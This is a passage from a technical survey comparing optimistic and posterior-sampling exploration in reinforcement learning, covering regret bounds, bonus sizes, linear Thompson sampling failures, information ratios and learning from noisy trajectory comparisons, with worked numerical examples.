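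UCBVI avoids the excess across states because its bonus only has to cover the error in one number, the expected value of the next state, whereas UCRL2 has to cover the errors in S separate probabilities. The example with 100 rewards shows how much this helps. If the errors are normal, a box that contains all 100 rewards with 95% probability allows the average to be 0.69 too high. An ellipsoid with the same guarantee still allows 0.22, because it has to cover errors in every direction. A 95% interval for the average itself allows only 0.04 and is easier to compute than the ellipsoid.

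The better version of UCBVI limits the excess across time by setting its bonus according to how much the estimated values of the next states vary, so a state with nearly certain consequences gets a small bonus. The proof uses the fact that the variances of the next-state values over an episode sum to at most the variance of the total reward. In a 20-step episode with rewards between 0 and 1, the total lies between 0 and 20, so its variance is at most 100. Bounding each step's variance separately by its worst case of 100 would only limit the sum to 2,000.

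The resulting regret bound grows as √(HSAT), up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible worst-case rate. Osband and Van Roy conjectured the same rate for posterior sampling's Bayesian regret, and *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* proved it. This result doesn't follow from the factor-of-two theorem, because UCBVI's optimistic values need not be the values of any single model in a confidence set. In theory, optimism therefore matches posterior sampling on problems with a modest number of states, without the heavy computation that Osband and Van Roy feared. Their objection still applies to linear bandits.

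However, the best rate for UCBVI applies only after a long initial period. Azar and colleagues require T to be at least H³S³A, with SA at least H. For the chain of length 100, that means 20 billion episodes, 2,000 times as many as in the longest runs of the chain experiment. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, removes this initial period with a version of the MVP algorithm, whose guarantee has the best rate for any number of episodes. However, this version's larger constants cause trouble in experiments.

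### The cost of guaranteed optimism

A standard bonus has to keep every estimate above the true value, for every action at every step of every episode. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) shows how this requirement slows learning. The usual bonus is proportional to the square root of log(K/δ), where K is the number of episodes and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With a million episodes and δ = 0.01, the bonus is about 4.3 standard errors, and shrinking it to the current size of one standard error takes 18 times as much data. The extra factor also appears in the regret, and a more careful proof can't remove it because the bonus itself is too large.

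The MORE-UCBVI algorithm uses a logarithm that shrinks as the learner gathers data, and it lets some estimates fall below the true value. It is the first algorithm to match the best possible worst-case rate without an extra logarithmic factor, provided there are enough episodes. Posterior sampling also avoids the slower learning that comes from guaranteeing optimism, since its sampled values can fall below the true ones.

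Lee and Oh (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism*, had already relaxed the guarantee in a simpler way. Their algorithm, EQO, uses a bonus of c/N, where c is a single constant and N is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state. When N quadruples, this bonus falls to a quarter of its size, while a bonus proportional to 1/√N falls only to half.

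An algorithm with a good rate can still have large bonuses. The table uses a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, 100,000 episodes and a 5% chance of failure, where no episode can earn more than 10. As long as an action's bonus is above 10, its estimated value stays at the maximum, whatever the learner observes about the action. The table shows how many tries it takes for the bonus to fall below 10 when each algorithm uses the constants from its proof. It includes a smaller version of UCBVI's simple bonus from *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025).

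| Algorithm | Tries before the bonus falls below 10 |
|---|---|
| UCBVI, simple bonus | 22,500 |
| UCBVI, simple bonus with smaller constants | 2,250 |
| UCBVI, variance-based bonus | 130 to 250 |
| EQO | 100 |
| MORE-UCBVI | 23 million |

MORE-UCBVI has the best rate of all, but it would learn nothing in this problem because it needs far more tries than there are episodes. Zamir and colleagues did not try to optimise its constants and expect that large improvements are possible. Posterior sampling does not need a minimum number of tries before it can start learning. When values lie between 0 and 10, the sampled value of the next state has a standard deviation of at most 5 before any data and, with a typical prior, at most 1 after 25 tries.

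### Experiments with better bonuses

These differences appear in practice. Lee and Oh report that many algorithms with the best worst-case rates often do worse than UCRL2, even though its worst-case rate is poorer. In their experiments, EQO had lower regret and needed less computing time than the earlier algorithms.

Drago and colleagues compared several bonuses on small random problems and on RiverSwim with five states and ten steps. On the random problems, UCBVI with its variance-based bonus did far better than MVP or UCBVI with the simple bonus. On RiverSwim, MVP's regret was still growing linearly with the number of episodes when the experiment ended. Dividing the main term of the variance-based bonus by √2 cut the measured regret by a factor of 1.87. This is close to the expected factor of 2, because the number of tries needed to rule out a poor action grows with the square of the bonus.

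Drago and colleagues' experiments show that smaller bonuses help, but they didn't test whether smaller bonuses close the gap with posterior sampling. Two studies from 2022 compared the methods directly. One, *From Dirichlet to Rubin*, used a grid of five connected rooms with 129 states. Posterior sampling had much lower regret than UCBVI, even though UCBVI used a simplified bonus that doesn't always guarantee optimism. But another optimistic algorithm, Incr-Bayes-UCBVI, did about as well as posterior sampling. It takes a high quantile of a posterior distribution over the value of each action instead of adding a bonus.

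*Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (2022) reports a similar pattern on a grid with 100 states, four actions and 50 steps. Its algorithm draws several samples from the posterior and uses the most favourable. It performed about as well as ordinary posterior sampling and better than UCBVI, though the averages come from only four runs. On the chain, Osband and Van Roy also found that using the most favourable of several samples made almost no difference.

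These results support the part of the 2017 explanation that attributes optimism's slower learning to poor confidence sets, and they are evidence against random choice being better in general. Optimism does about as well as posterior sampling when it uses the same posterior to measure uncertainty. It learns more slowly when its margin is designed for the worst case and the problem is much more predictable. In the five-room grid, for example, the outcomes of actions varied little, and the paper suggests that the algorithms using a posterior benefited more from this than UCBVI did.

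A learner can also use a posterior without sampling from it or adding a bonus. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) replaces each reward with a weighted average of the estimated reward and the learner's uncertainty, giving uncertainty more weight when it is high. If the estimated reward is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a plain bonus would give 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, while this rule gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. The learner therefore relies less on a reward estimate that may be wrong. Ma and Lee report that the method learned efficiently and consistently on problems with rare rewards, long episodes and random transitions.

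### When posterior sampling fails

Posterior sampling's advantage depends on a posterior that describes the learner's uncertainty well. When Osband and Van Roy varied the prior over several orders of magnitude on a chain of length 10, performance barely changed. However, a learner that assumed far too little noise in the rewards failed with some random seeds.

For example, suppose an action's reward has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the prior on that mean has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the first observed reward is −1. A learner that assumes the correct noise then has a posterior with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.71, so 24% of its draws are still positive. A learner that assumes a noise standard deviation of 0.1 has a posterior with mean −0.99 and standard deviation 0.10, so it will almost never draw a positive value. If the alternative's reward is 0, this learner will almost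 never try the action again and discover its mistake.

For large models, such as neural networks, the learner usually has to approximate the posterior. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, prove that even a small approximation error can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds if the error never shrinks, because the learner may explore too little or too much.

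For instance, suppose the exact posterior gives option B a 1% chance of being better than A, but the approximation gives it no chance. The learner never tries B, so if B is better by 0.1, it loses 0.1 in every round. If the approximation instead keeps giving B a 1% chance long after the data have shown it to be worse by 0.1, the learner loses an average of 0.001 per round forever. Phan and colleagues show that a small amount of forced exploration can help with some errors of the first kind, even large ones.

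The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of such errors, can hide the problem because its value depends on which of the two distributions comes first. When the approximation drops B's 1% chance, the divergence is about 0.01 in one direction and infinite in the other. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) proves that if only one direction is kept small, the regret of posterior sampling can still grow steadily in the worst case. The same is true of optimistic algorithms that take a quantile of the approximate posterior, so switching to them doesn't fix a bad approximation. Controlling both directions makes slower growth possible.

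Even an exact posterior doesn't help when the most informative action is one the learner knows to be poor. In the example with 100 options and one revealing option, neither rule chose the revealing option, which would have given the answer. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) finds that information-directed sampling often has lower regret than posterior sampling, sometimes dramatically lower, in problems where it helps to seek information deliberately. Posterior sampling can also be improved in simpler problems. With two options, Qu and colleagues applied one step of a standard policy-improvement method to posterior sampling, choosing each action by its immediate regret and its effect on later regret. This removed much of the difference between posterior sampling and their optimised policy.

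## Average-case and worst-case guarantees with numerical rewards

Although posterior sampling often beats optimism in experiments, its worst-case guarantee can be weaker. In the linear bandit, for example, option x has an average reward of x·θ, where θ is a vector of d unknown coefficients. Over T rounds, optimism has worst-case regret of order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in general. The general worst-case bound for posterior sampling is of order d^(3/2)√T and applies only to a version that samples from a wider distribution than the posterior.

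With 100 coefficients, the weaker bound is ten times as large, so guaranteeing the same average regret per round takes 100 times as many rounds. The gap disappears when regret is averaged over a correct prior, because posterior sampling then also has regret of order d√T.

### Why the proof widens the distribution

Abeille and Lazaric (2016), in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*, show where the extra √d comes from. Their learner fits an estimate θ̂ to the past rewards and then samples

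$$\tilde\theta = \hat\theta + \beta V^{-1/2}\eta,$$

where V records how much data the learner has in each direction, η is random noise, and β is the radius of a confidence ellipsoid around θ̂. The learner picks the option x that is best for θ̃. If J(θ) is the value of the best option when the coefficients are θ, the regret of a round again splits into an underestimate of the best value, J(θ*) − J(θ̃), and an overestimate of the chosen option, x·θ̃ − x·θ*.

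The overestimate shrinks with more data, as before, but the underestimate is harder to control. The earlier proofs used optimism or a correct prior to do this. Posterior sampling has neither in the worst case, because θ* is fixed and the estimate may be wrong in the most harmful direction. The proof therefore has to show that the samples are optimistic often enough, where a sample is optimistic if J(θ̃) is at least J(θ*).

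Suppose there are d = 100 coefficients, with errors scaled so that the posterior has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The error in the estimate then has a typical length of √100 = 10. If it points in a random direction, only about 1 unit of it affects the best option's estimated value, and a posterior sample often makes up for that. If the whole error lowers that value, the sample has to move 10 standard deviations in one direction to make up for it, which happens less than once in 10²³ draws. Multiplying the standard deviation by √d = 10 raises the probability to 16%. In the formula above, β is of order √d and provides this widening.

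Abeille and Lazaric assume only two properties of the noise η. Its component in any given direction must exceed 1 with at least some fixed positive probability, and its length must rarely be much more than √d. Normal noise has both properties, and so does a uniform draw from a ball of radius √d. The result therefore applies to randomised exploration with any such noise, even if the sampling distribution isn't a posterior.

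An optimistic sample also helps in later rounds. J is convex, and its gradient at any θ is the best option for that θ, so the underestimate in any round is limited by the learner's uncertainty about the option it picks after an optimistic sample. The learner picks such options in a constant fraction of rounds, so that uncertainty keeps shrinking. However, a typical sample now lies √d times as far from the estimate as the edge of the confidence ellipsoid, which multiplies the regret bound by √d.

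Making the noise more optimistic doesn't remove this factor. *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations* (Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári, 2026) replaces the noise in each option's score with its absolute value, so that it can only raise the score. This takes one extra optimisation per round and makes the average score of any fixed option equal its upper confidence bound. But the learner picks an option partly because its noise is large, and when there are options in every direction, the largest noise is about √d times the typical size, so the bound is still of order d^(3/2)√T. A version that uses the largest of several draws approaches optimism as the number of draws grows. It did well in experiments with a moderate number of draws, but whether any finite number removes the factor is an open problem.

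### Problems where ordinary posterior sampling gets stuck

The widening is more than a convenience of the proof. Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, construct problems where the ordinary version's regret grows in proportion to T for a time that is exponential in d. One of them has a fixed set of three options. In the following version there are 1,200 coefficients, all equal to 1:

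- Option O is a list of zeros. Its average reward is 0, and trying it reveals nothing about the coefficients.
- Option B has −1/20 in the first 400 places and 0 elsewhere, so its average reward is −20.
- Option C has −1/20 in the first 400 places and 1/20 in the other 800, so its average reward is 20.

The learner's prior gives each coefficient a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the learner assumes noise with the same standard deviation. In the first round it picks B with probability 25%. If the reward is −20, its estimate for B falls to −10, and so does its estimate for C, which uses the same 400 coefficients. The posterior standard deviation for C is only 1.6, so the sampled value for C is positive about once in 8 billion rounds. Until that happens, the learner keeps picking O, loses 20 in every round and learns nothing.

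An optimistic learner would try C in the second round, because its confidence ellipsoid must extend at least √1200, or about 35, standard deviations in every direction. Widening the sampling distribution by the same factor gives C more than a one-in-three chance of being tried in that round.

The problem is that the coefficients all deviate from their prior means in the same direction, which is nearly impossible under the prior. Each deviates by one standard deviation, which is not unusual on its own. If every coefficient were 0.1 instead of 1, the learner would pick C about a quarter of the time after trying B.

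In Hamidi and Bayati's other example, the learner fails because the rewards are less noisy than it assumes. It tries two options once each, then chooses one of them to try again. If it assumes a noise standard deviation of 1 but the rewards have no noise, the sum of its two estimates is too high by 0.054 on average, even when the prior is correct. Over 10,000 such pairs, the excess grows to 543, while the learner's posterior standard deviation for the total is only 91. An option whose reward falls as the total rises then looks much worse than it is, and the learner may not try it for an exponentially long time.

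Such problems need a particular combination of options. Hamidi and Bayati also simulated an ordinary problem, with 50 coefficients and 100 random options in each round. They compared the ordinary version, the fully widened version, and a rule that used the full widening only when the data covered some directions much better than others. The third rule's regret was much closer to the ordinary version's than to the fully widened version's. They also prove that if the best options are diverse enough and the data cover all directions fairly evenly, the necessary widening doesn't grow with d, apart from logarithmic factors.

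The theory and the experiments seem to disagree largely because experiments usually test the ordinary version of posterior sampling, while the general worst-case theorem covers a version that explores more than most problems require.

Widening also helps with analysing the data afterwards. When several options are equally good, ordinary posterior sampling can divide its trials among them in unpredictable proportions, which can invalidate the usual confidence intervals. In *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, Yan and Zhong (2026) prove that with K options, either a wider distribution or an added bonus makes the proportions predictable and the intervals valid. The widening can grow arbitrarily slowly, so the extra regret is mild.

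### Problems that need no widening

For some sets of options, ordinary posterior sampling already has the best possible rate. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, prove a worst-case bound of order d√T log T when the set is smooth and strongly convex, the simplest example being a ball. The boundary of such a set curves everywhere, without corners or flat sides.

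On a ball, a small error in the sampled coefficients leads to an option slightly different from the best one. Suppose the options form a disc of radius 1 and the true θ has length 1 and points right. A sample that is off by 0.1 radians lowers the expected reward by only about 0.005. The chosen option has a vertical component of about 0.1, so its reward gives the learner some information about the vertical coefficient and improves its estimate even when the sample isn't optimistic. The earlier proofs did not use this information.

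By contrast, option O in Hamidi and Bayati's example incurs high regret, provides no information, and has no slightly better neighbour for the learner to move to. The two results are consistent because the better bound assumes a smooth and strongly convex set of options, which a finite list never is.

### Tilting the posterior towards good models

A learner can also get stuck on the worse option when there are only two. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example with N equally likely models. Option 1 has a reward of 0.5 in all of them, so choosing it doesn't help identify the true model. Option 2 has a reward of 1 in the true model and at most 0.4 in every other. Posterior sampling therefore tries option 2 only when it draws the true model. With 1,000 models, this takes 1,000 rounds on average, and the total reward is about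 500 lower than if it had chosen option 2 from the start.

If the rewards have no noise and each of the 1,000 models is equally likely to be the true one, the Bayesian regret in this example is only about 0.8. The loss of 500 occurs under one model, so it contributes 0.5 to the average. Under the other 999, the learner tries option 2 once and loses 0.3 on average.

Zhang's remedy is to give extra weight to models that promise a high reward. When the same options are available in every round, the sampling distribution after t rounds is

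$$p_t(\theta) \propto p_0(\theta)\,\exp\left(-c\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(f_\theta(a_s) - r_s\big)^2 + \lambda\, t\,\min\{b,\ \max_a f_\theta(a)\}\right),$$

where p₀ is the prior, f_θ(a) is the average reward of option a in model θ, a_s and r_s are the option and reward in round s, and c is a positive constant. The first term in the exponent lowers the weight of models that fit the data badly. The second raises the weight of models whose best option pays well, up to a cap b, and λ sets its strength. With λ = 0 this is ordinary posterior sampling.

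In the example with 1,000 models, setting λ = 0.1 multiplies the true model's weight relative to the others by e^0.05 in each round. If the learner still hasn't tried option 2 after 138 rounds, the true model has as much weight as the other 999 combined. When a model wrongly predicts a high reward, the learner tries the option with the highest predicted reward under that model and gets less than predicted, and the squared-error term then removes the model.

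For linear bandits, Zhang proves a worst-case bound of order d√(T log T), which matches the bound for optimism and doesn't require a correct prior or noise model. The theorem sets λ roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so the tilt is weak when the learner has many rounds. The main disadvantage of the tilt is that the learner has to sample approximately, because the tilted distribution usually has no simple formula, even where the ordinary posterior does. In a simulation with 100 coefficients, Zhang sampled using noisy gradient steps, and the tilt reduced regret. That problem suited the method, since one option had a reward of 1 and all the others had rewards of at most 0.2.

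### The information ratio

A Bayesian regret bound requires neither Zhang's tilt nor confidence sets. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) bounds the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling using the same ratio that information-directed sampling minimises. This information ratio, written Γ_t, is the squared expected regret in round t divided by the expected information gain. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) interprets it roughly as the regret incurred for each bit of information. If the ratio never exceeds Γ, a learner can have high expected regret in a round only if its expected information gain is also high.

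The bound follows in three lines. Let A* be the best option, H(A*) the entropy of its prior distribution, and I_t the information gained in round t. Then

$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}_T \le \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\Gamma I_t} \le \sqrt{\Gamma T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t} \le \sqrt{\Gamma\, H(A^*)\, T}.$$

The first step uses the definition of the ratio, and the second uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last step holds because the learner can't gain more information about the best option than it lacked at the start.

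If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy prove that the ratio Γ for posterior sampling is at most K/2 with K options and at most d/2 in a d-dimensional linear bandit. For 100 options that are equally likely to be best, H(A*) = log 100 ≈ 4.6. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret bound using K/2 is about 1,520, but if the rewards depend linearly on ten coefficients, it falls to about 480. If the prior also gives one option a 90% chance of being best and divides the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.78 and the bound falls to about 200. Bounds based on confidence sets usually don't improve when the prior is informative.

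The same argument limits how often the expected regret can be large. Qu and colleagues point out that the sum of the squared expected regrets stays finite even over infinitely many rounds. With two options, Γ is at most 1 and the entropy is at most 0.69, so the sum is at most 0.69 on average. The expected regret is therefore 0.1 or more in at most 69 rounds on average.

With infinitely many options, the entropy can be infinite, which makes the bound useless. But neighbouring options in a linear bandit have similar rewards, so the learner doesn't need to identify the best one exactly. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) uses this by measuring information about an approximate version of the parameters. Russo and Van Roy instead group the options into a finite set, which gives a bound of order d√(T log T) for linear bandits.

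The inequality with Γ and H(A*) holds for any kind of feedback. But the limits K/2 and d/2 assume that the learner observes the reward of the option it picks, so they don't automatically apply to a learner that sees only comparisons.

### Bounds for tabular problems

The best rates for the two approaches now match in tabular Markov decision processes, which have a modest number of states. The table gives the leading rates without logarithmic factors, where T is the number of individual steps. The last column compares the rates for S = H = 100.

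| Algorithm | Regret bound | Kind of guarantee | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | HS√(AT) | Worst case | 100 |
| Posterior sampling, 2013 analysis | HS√(AT) | Bayesian | 100 |
| Posterior sampling, 2017 analysis | H√(SAT) | Bayesian | 10 |
| UCBVI and MVP | √(HSAT) | Worst case | 1 |
| Posterior sampling, 2026 analysis | √(HSAT) | Bayesian | 1 |

The 2013 analysis used UCRL2's confidence sets, so its bound had the same excess dependence on the number of states, S. In 2017, Osband and Van Roy removed a factor of √S with a direct argument, for priors that give each state–action pair an independent Dirichlet distribution over next states. As with UCBVI's bonus, only the error in the expected value of the next state matters. They used stochastic optimism to compare this error with a normal variable whose spread depends on the range of values and the number of visits, but not on S.

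The 2026 analysis, in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, removed the remaining factor of √H, as they had conjectured.

Posterior sampling's bounds in the table are averages over a prior, so the guarantees aren't equivalent even though the rates match. Extra optimism can provide a worst-case guarantee here too. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* proves a worst-case bound of the best possible order, up to logarithmic factors, for a version of posterior sampling that draws several samples and uses the most favourable one.

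### What a Bayesian bound means when the prior is wrong

As in the earlier example where RiverSwim had a prior probability of 1%, the regret on a single problem can reach, but not exceed, the Bayesian regret divided by that problem's prior probability. In Zhang's example, the Bayesian regret was 0.8 and each model had a prior probability of 1/1,000, so the regret on any one model could be at most 800. The worst model's regret was about 500, fairly close to this limit.

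However, most priors over coefficients or transition probabilities are continuous and give every individual problem a probability of zero. The guarantee then depends on how much more likely a set of problems is in reality than under the prior, and small errors in many coefficients can multiply into a large ratio. Suppose 1,200 coefficients really vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, but the prior centres them on 0. A typical problem is then about 10²⁶⁰ times as likely in reality as under the prior, so the Bayesian bound is worthless. If the true centre is 0.1, the factor is about 400, and the guarantee is still very weak.

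A method can perform well even when its guarantee is useless. Osband and Van Roy found that varying the prior made little difference on the chain, and Hamidi and Bayati's learner got stuck only because one of its options revealed nothing. But a user who doubts the prior can't tell from the Bayesian bound whether the method will do well or get stuck. If a bad outcome would do serious harm, they need a method with a worst-case guarantee, such as optimism, a widened distribution or Zhang's tilt. Widening the distribution also works for comparisons between trajectories. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves a bound for this case that again grows as d^(3/2).

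Even with the right prior, posterior sampling can have low average regret and still incur rare large losses. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, study two options whose values have a correlation of 1/2. They prove that posterior sampling has regret of at least T/2 over T rounds with a probability that falls only as a power of T. A regret bound that holds with probability 1 − δ must therefore grow as a power of 1/δ, whereas for optimism it grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The power in their proof is 17, so after ten rounds the proven lower bound on the probability of such a loss is of order 10⁻¹⁷. They don't take the result as a sign that posterior sampling is unstable in practice.

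## What a noisy comparison between trajectories reveals

The guarantees for numerical rewards assume that a learner finds out roughly how good something is by trying it. This doesn't hold for comparisons, because a label depends only on how two trajectories differ, carries little information when one is much better, and applies to whole trajectories rather than individual steps.

### Only differences count

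Novoseller and colleagues represent a trajectory by a list x of visit counts, one for each state–action pair. In RiverSwim, x has 12 entries, which add up to 20 in a 20-step episode. If r is the list of unknown rewards, the trajectory's total is r·x, and the label depends only on

$$r \cdot x^1 - r \cdot x^2 = r \cdot (x^1 - x^2).$$

Anything the two trajectories have in common cancels in the comparison. If the learner swims left at the bank 15 times in each trajectory, it has taken that action 30 times, but the label gives no information about the action's reward. With numerical rewards, the learner would have 30 observations of that reward.

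Comparisons also can't reveal the overall level of the rewards when all episodes have the same length, because adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally. This is harmless because the constant doesn't change which policy is best.

The cancellation causes more trouble in proofs. The usual analysis of linear bandits bounds the sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{s<i} x_s x_s^\top\Big)^{-1} x_i,$$

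where x_i is the option in round i. Each term measures the learner's remaining uncertainty about the option it picks, and every pick enlarges the matrix and so shrinks later terms. With one coefficient, λ = 1 and every x_i = 1, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a million of them add up to only 14.4.

With comparisons, the learner incurs regret on both trajectories, so each round contributes a term for x¹ and another for x². But the matrix grows only through the difference x¹ − x². Novoseller and colleagues show how this makes the proof fail in a problem without random transitions. Suppose 99 comparisons with a difference of 1 have taught the learner the best policy, which has x = 1, and it runs this policy twice in every later round. The difference is then always zero, so the matrix stays at 100 and each round adds 2/100 to the sum. After a million rounds the sum is about 20,000 and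 still growing steadily, so this proof can't show that the algorithm works, even though the learner no longer loses any reward.

Novoseller and colleagues therefore use the information ratio, which compares regret directly with the information gained. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, instead keep a form of the counting argument. Their optimistic algorithm chooses each pair so that the round's regret is at most the algorithm's uncertainty about the gap between the two options. This uncertainty is zero when the algorithm compares an option with itself, so the bound on regret is also zero.

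### Lopsided comparisons

The information in a label also depends on the size of the gap. Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely data can determine a number. If the first trajectory wins with probability p, the Fisher information in one label about the gap is the squared slope of the link function divided by p(1 − p). The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), so for a logistic link the information is also p(1 − p).

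The last column of the table gives the standard deviation at which a numerical measurement of the gap would be as informative as one label.

| Gap in total reward | Chance that the worse trajectory wins | Information in one label | Equivalent measurement noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.197 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.105 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.0066 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.000045 | 148 |

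Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this effect saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. Suppose the true gap is 5 but the learner estimates it as 8. The learner predicts that the worse trajectory will win once in 3,000 comparisons, when the true rate is once in 150. After 50 comparisons there is still a 71% chance that the better trajectory has won them all, which would give the learner no reason to lower its estimate.

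When transitions are random, knowing which trajectory is better isn't enough to choose between policies. Suppose trajectory A is better than B, and B is better than C. One policy always produces B, while another produces A or C with equal probability. If A beats B by 8 and B beats C by 5, the second policy is better by 1.5 on average. If the two gaps are swapped, it is worse by 1.5. The learner therefore has to know the sizes of the gaps, and it can estimate them only very slowly from lopsided comparisons.

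Comparing very similar trajectories also gives the learner little information. Suppose two kinds of step differ in reward by 0.1 and the learner wants to estimate that difference. If the trajectories differ in m such steps, the gap in total reward is 0.1m, and a label's information about the per-step difference is m²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better trajectory wins. This is 0.25 for one step, 44 for 24 steps and only 0.45 for 100 steps. The most informative pair has a gap of about 2.4, at which the worse trajectory wins about once in 12 comparisons.

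Regret bounds usually summarise the problem by κ, the largest value of one divided by the slope. Since 1/p = 1 + e^(−z) and 1/(1 − p) = 1 + e^z for a gap of z, their product is 2 + e^z + e^(−z). If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, two totals can differ by at most H, so

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{H} + e^{-H}.$$

This is about 150 for H = 5, 22,000 for H = 10 and 485 million for H = 20.

The constant κ enters a proof at the step that converts the learner's errors about preference probabilities into errors about rewards. Unless the proof tracks which comparisons were lopsided, it must treat all of them as if they could be as uninformative as the worst. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore multiply the squared radius of their confidence ellipsoid by κ, which puts √κ in their regret bound. Wu and Sun's bound also contains √κ, while the bound of Pacchiano and colleagues contains κ.

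The average regret in these bounds falls as 1/√T, so a factor of √κ multiplies the number of rounds needed for a given guarantee by κ, and a factor of κ multiplies it by κ². With H = 10, κ is 22,000 and κ² is 485 million. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) makes the same improvement, from κ to √κ, for comparisons where a neural network models the rewards.

### Weakening the exponential dependence

The size of the gaps depends partly on what the learner chooses to compare. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, study language models, where each episode is a single response and R_max is the range of possible rewards. They point out that good and excellent responses look alike when compared with a weak one. If two responses have rewards 5 and 8 higher than the weak response's, they win 99.3% and 99.97% of the time. Against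 a response as good as the first of the two, they would win 50% and 95% of the time.

The SE-POPO algorithm works in stages. In each stage it compares new responses with those of a fixed policy, and the policy it learns becomes the fixed policy for the next stage. While the fixed policy is far from the best policy, each stage improves on it by at least a constant amount of reward, so about R_max stages are enough. By the last stage the gaps in reward are small, so a loss in win probability translates into a loss in reward without an exponential factor.

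The number of comparisons in their guarantee grows as the seventh power of R_max, whereas in earlier guarantees it grew exponentially. This matters most for very large ranges. At R_max = 10, the seventh power is 10 million and e^(R_max) is only 22,000. The seventh power is smaller only when R_max is above about 22.

A small experiment supports the reasoning about opponents. Chen and colleagues trained a language model in rounds. When they drew both responses from the current policy, the win rate against the initial model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% between the second and third rounds. It rose less, from 86.8% to 89.4%, when they drew one of the responses from the initial model.

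Two papers from September 2026 remove the exponential factor from the main term of the regret bound. Both use the fact that a learner with low regret on both options compares two nearly optimal options, so the gap between them is small and the slope is near 1/4. Zhang and colleagues stress that both options have to be good, because a poor second option makes the comparison lopsided even when the first is good.

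For rewards that depend linearly on d coefficients, Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove a bound of order

$$d\sqrt{\frac{T}{1/4}} + \kappa d^3,$$

ignoring logarithms. The first term has the same rate as for numerical rewards, and they conclude that comparisons can be as statistically efficient as direct observations of reward.

That conclusion applies to very long runs. With d = 10 and κ = 22,000, the second term is 22 million, and the first term doesn't reach that size until T is about 1.2 trillion. For the first two million rounds, the bound is larger than the most the learner could lose. The corresponding term in Zhang and colleagues' bound contains κ² and is even larger.

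In simulations with 30 options and only 2,000 rounds, Ben Yahmed and colleagues' algorithm still had lower regret than earlier methods, including one based on posterior sampling. They attribute this to its handling of κ, though the algorithms also choose their pairs differently.

Neither paper covers decision processes with random transitions, and the central argument doesn't directly apply to them because two runs of the same optimal policy can have very different total rewards. In RiverSwim, one swimmer may reach the far end early while another drifts back, so comparisons can stay lopsided even after the learner has found the best policy.

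### Dividing the credit between steps

A 20-step episode with numerical rewards gives the learner 20 observations, each for a known state and action. A comparison between two such episodes gives it one bit about all 40 steps, and the learner has to work out which of those steps account for the judgement. This problem is called credit assignment.

Novoseller and colleagues' simplest solution is Bayesian linear regression. They score the label as y = 1/2 if the first trajectory wins and −1/2 if it loses, and assume that the probability of winning is 1/2 plus the gap. The average label then equals r·(x¹ − x²), so the learner can fit the rewards to the labels as in ordinary regression. Let each row of the matrix X hold the difference x¹ − x² for one comparison, let σ be the assumed standard deviation of the labels, and let each reward have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The posterior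 is normal, with mean and covariance

$$\mu = (X^\top X + \sigma^2\lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y, \qquad \Sigma = \sigma^2 (X^\top X + \sigma^2\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

For example, suppose a self-driving car can cruise, change lanes or brake hard, and the reward depends only on which of these it does. A passenger prefers a drive with two steps of cruising and one lane change to a drive with two lane changes and one hard stop. The difference in counts is (2, −1, −1). If the prior and the labels both have a standard deviation of 1/2, then σ²λ = 1 and the formula gives

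$$\mu = \frac{1}{1 + (4 + 1 + 1)} \cdot \frac{1}{2} \cdot (2, -1, -1) \approx (0.14,\, -0.07,\, -0.07).$$

The lane change and the hard stop get equal blame because the losing drive contained one more of each. A second comparison can separate them, for example if the passenger prefers two steps of cruising plus a lane change to two steps of cruising plus a hard stop.

| Step | Difference in first pair | Estimate after one label | Difference in second pair | Estimate after two labels |
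|---|---|---|---|---|
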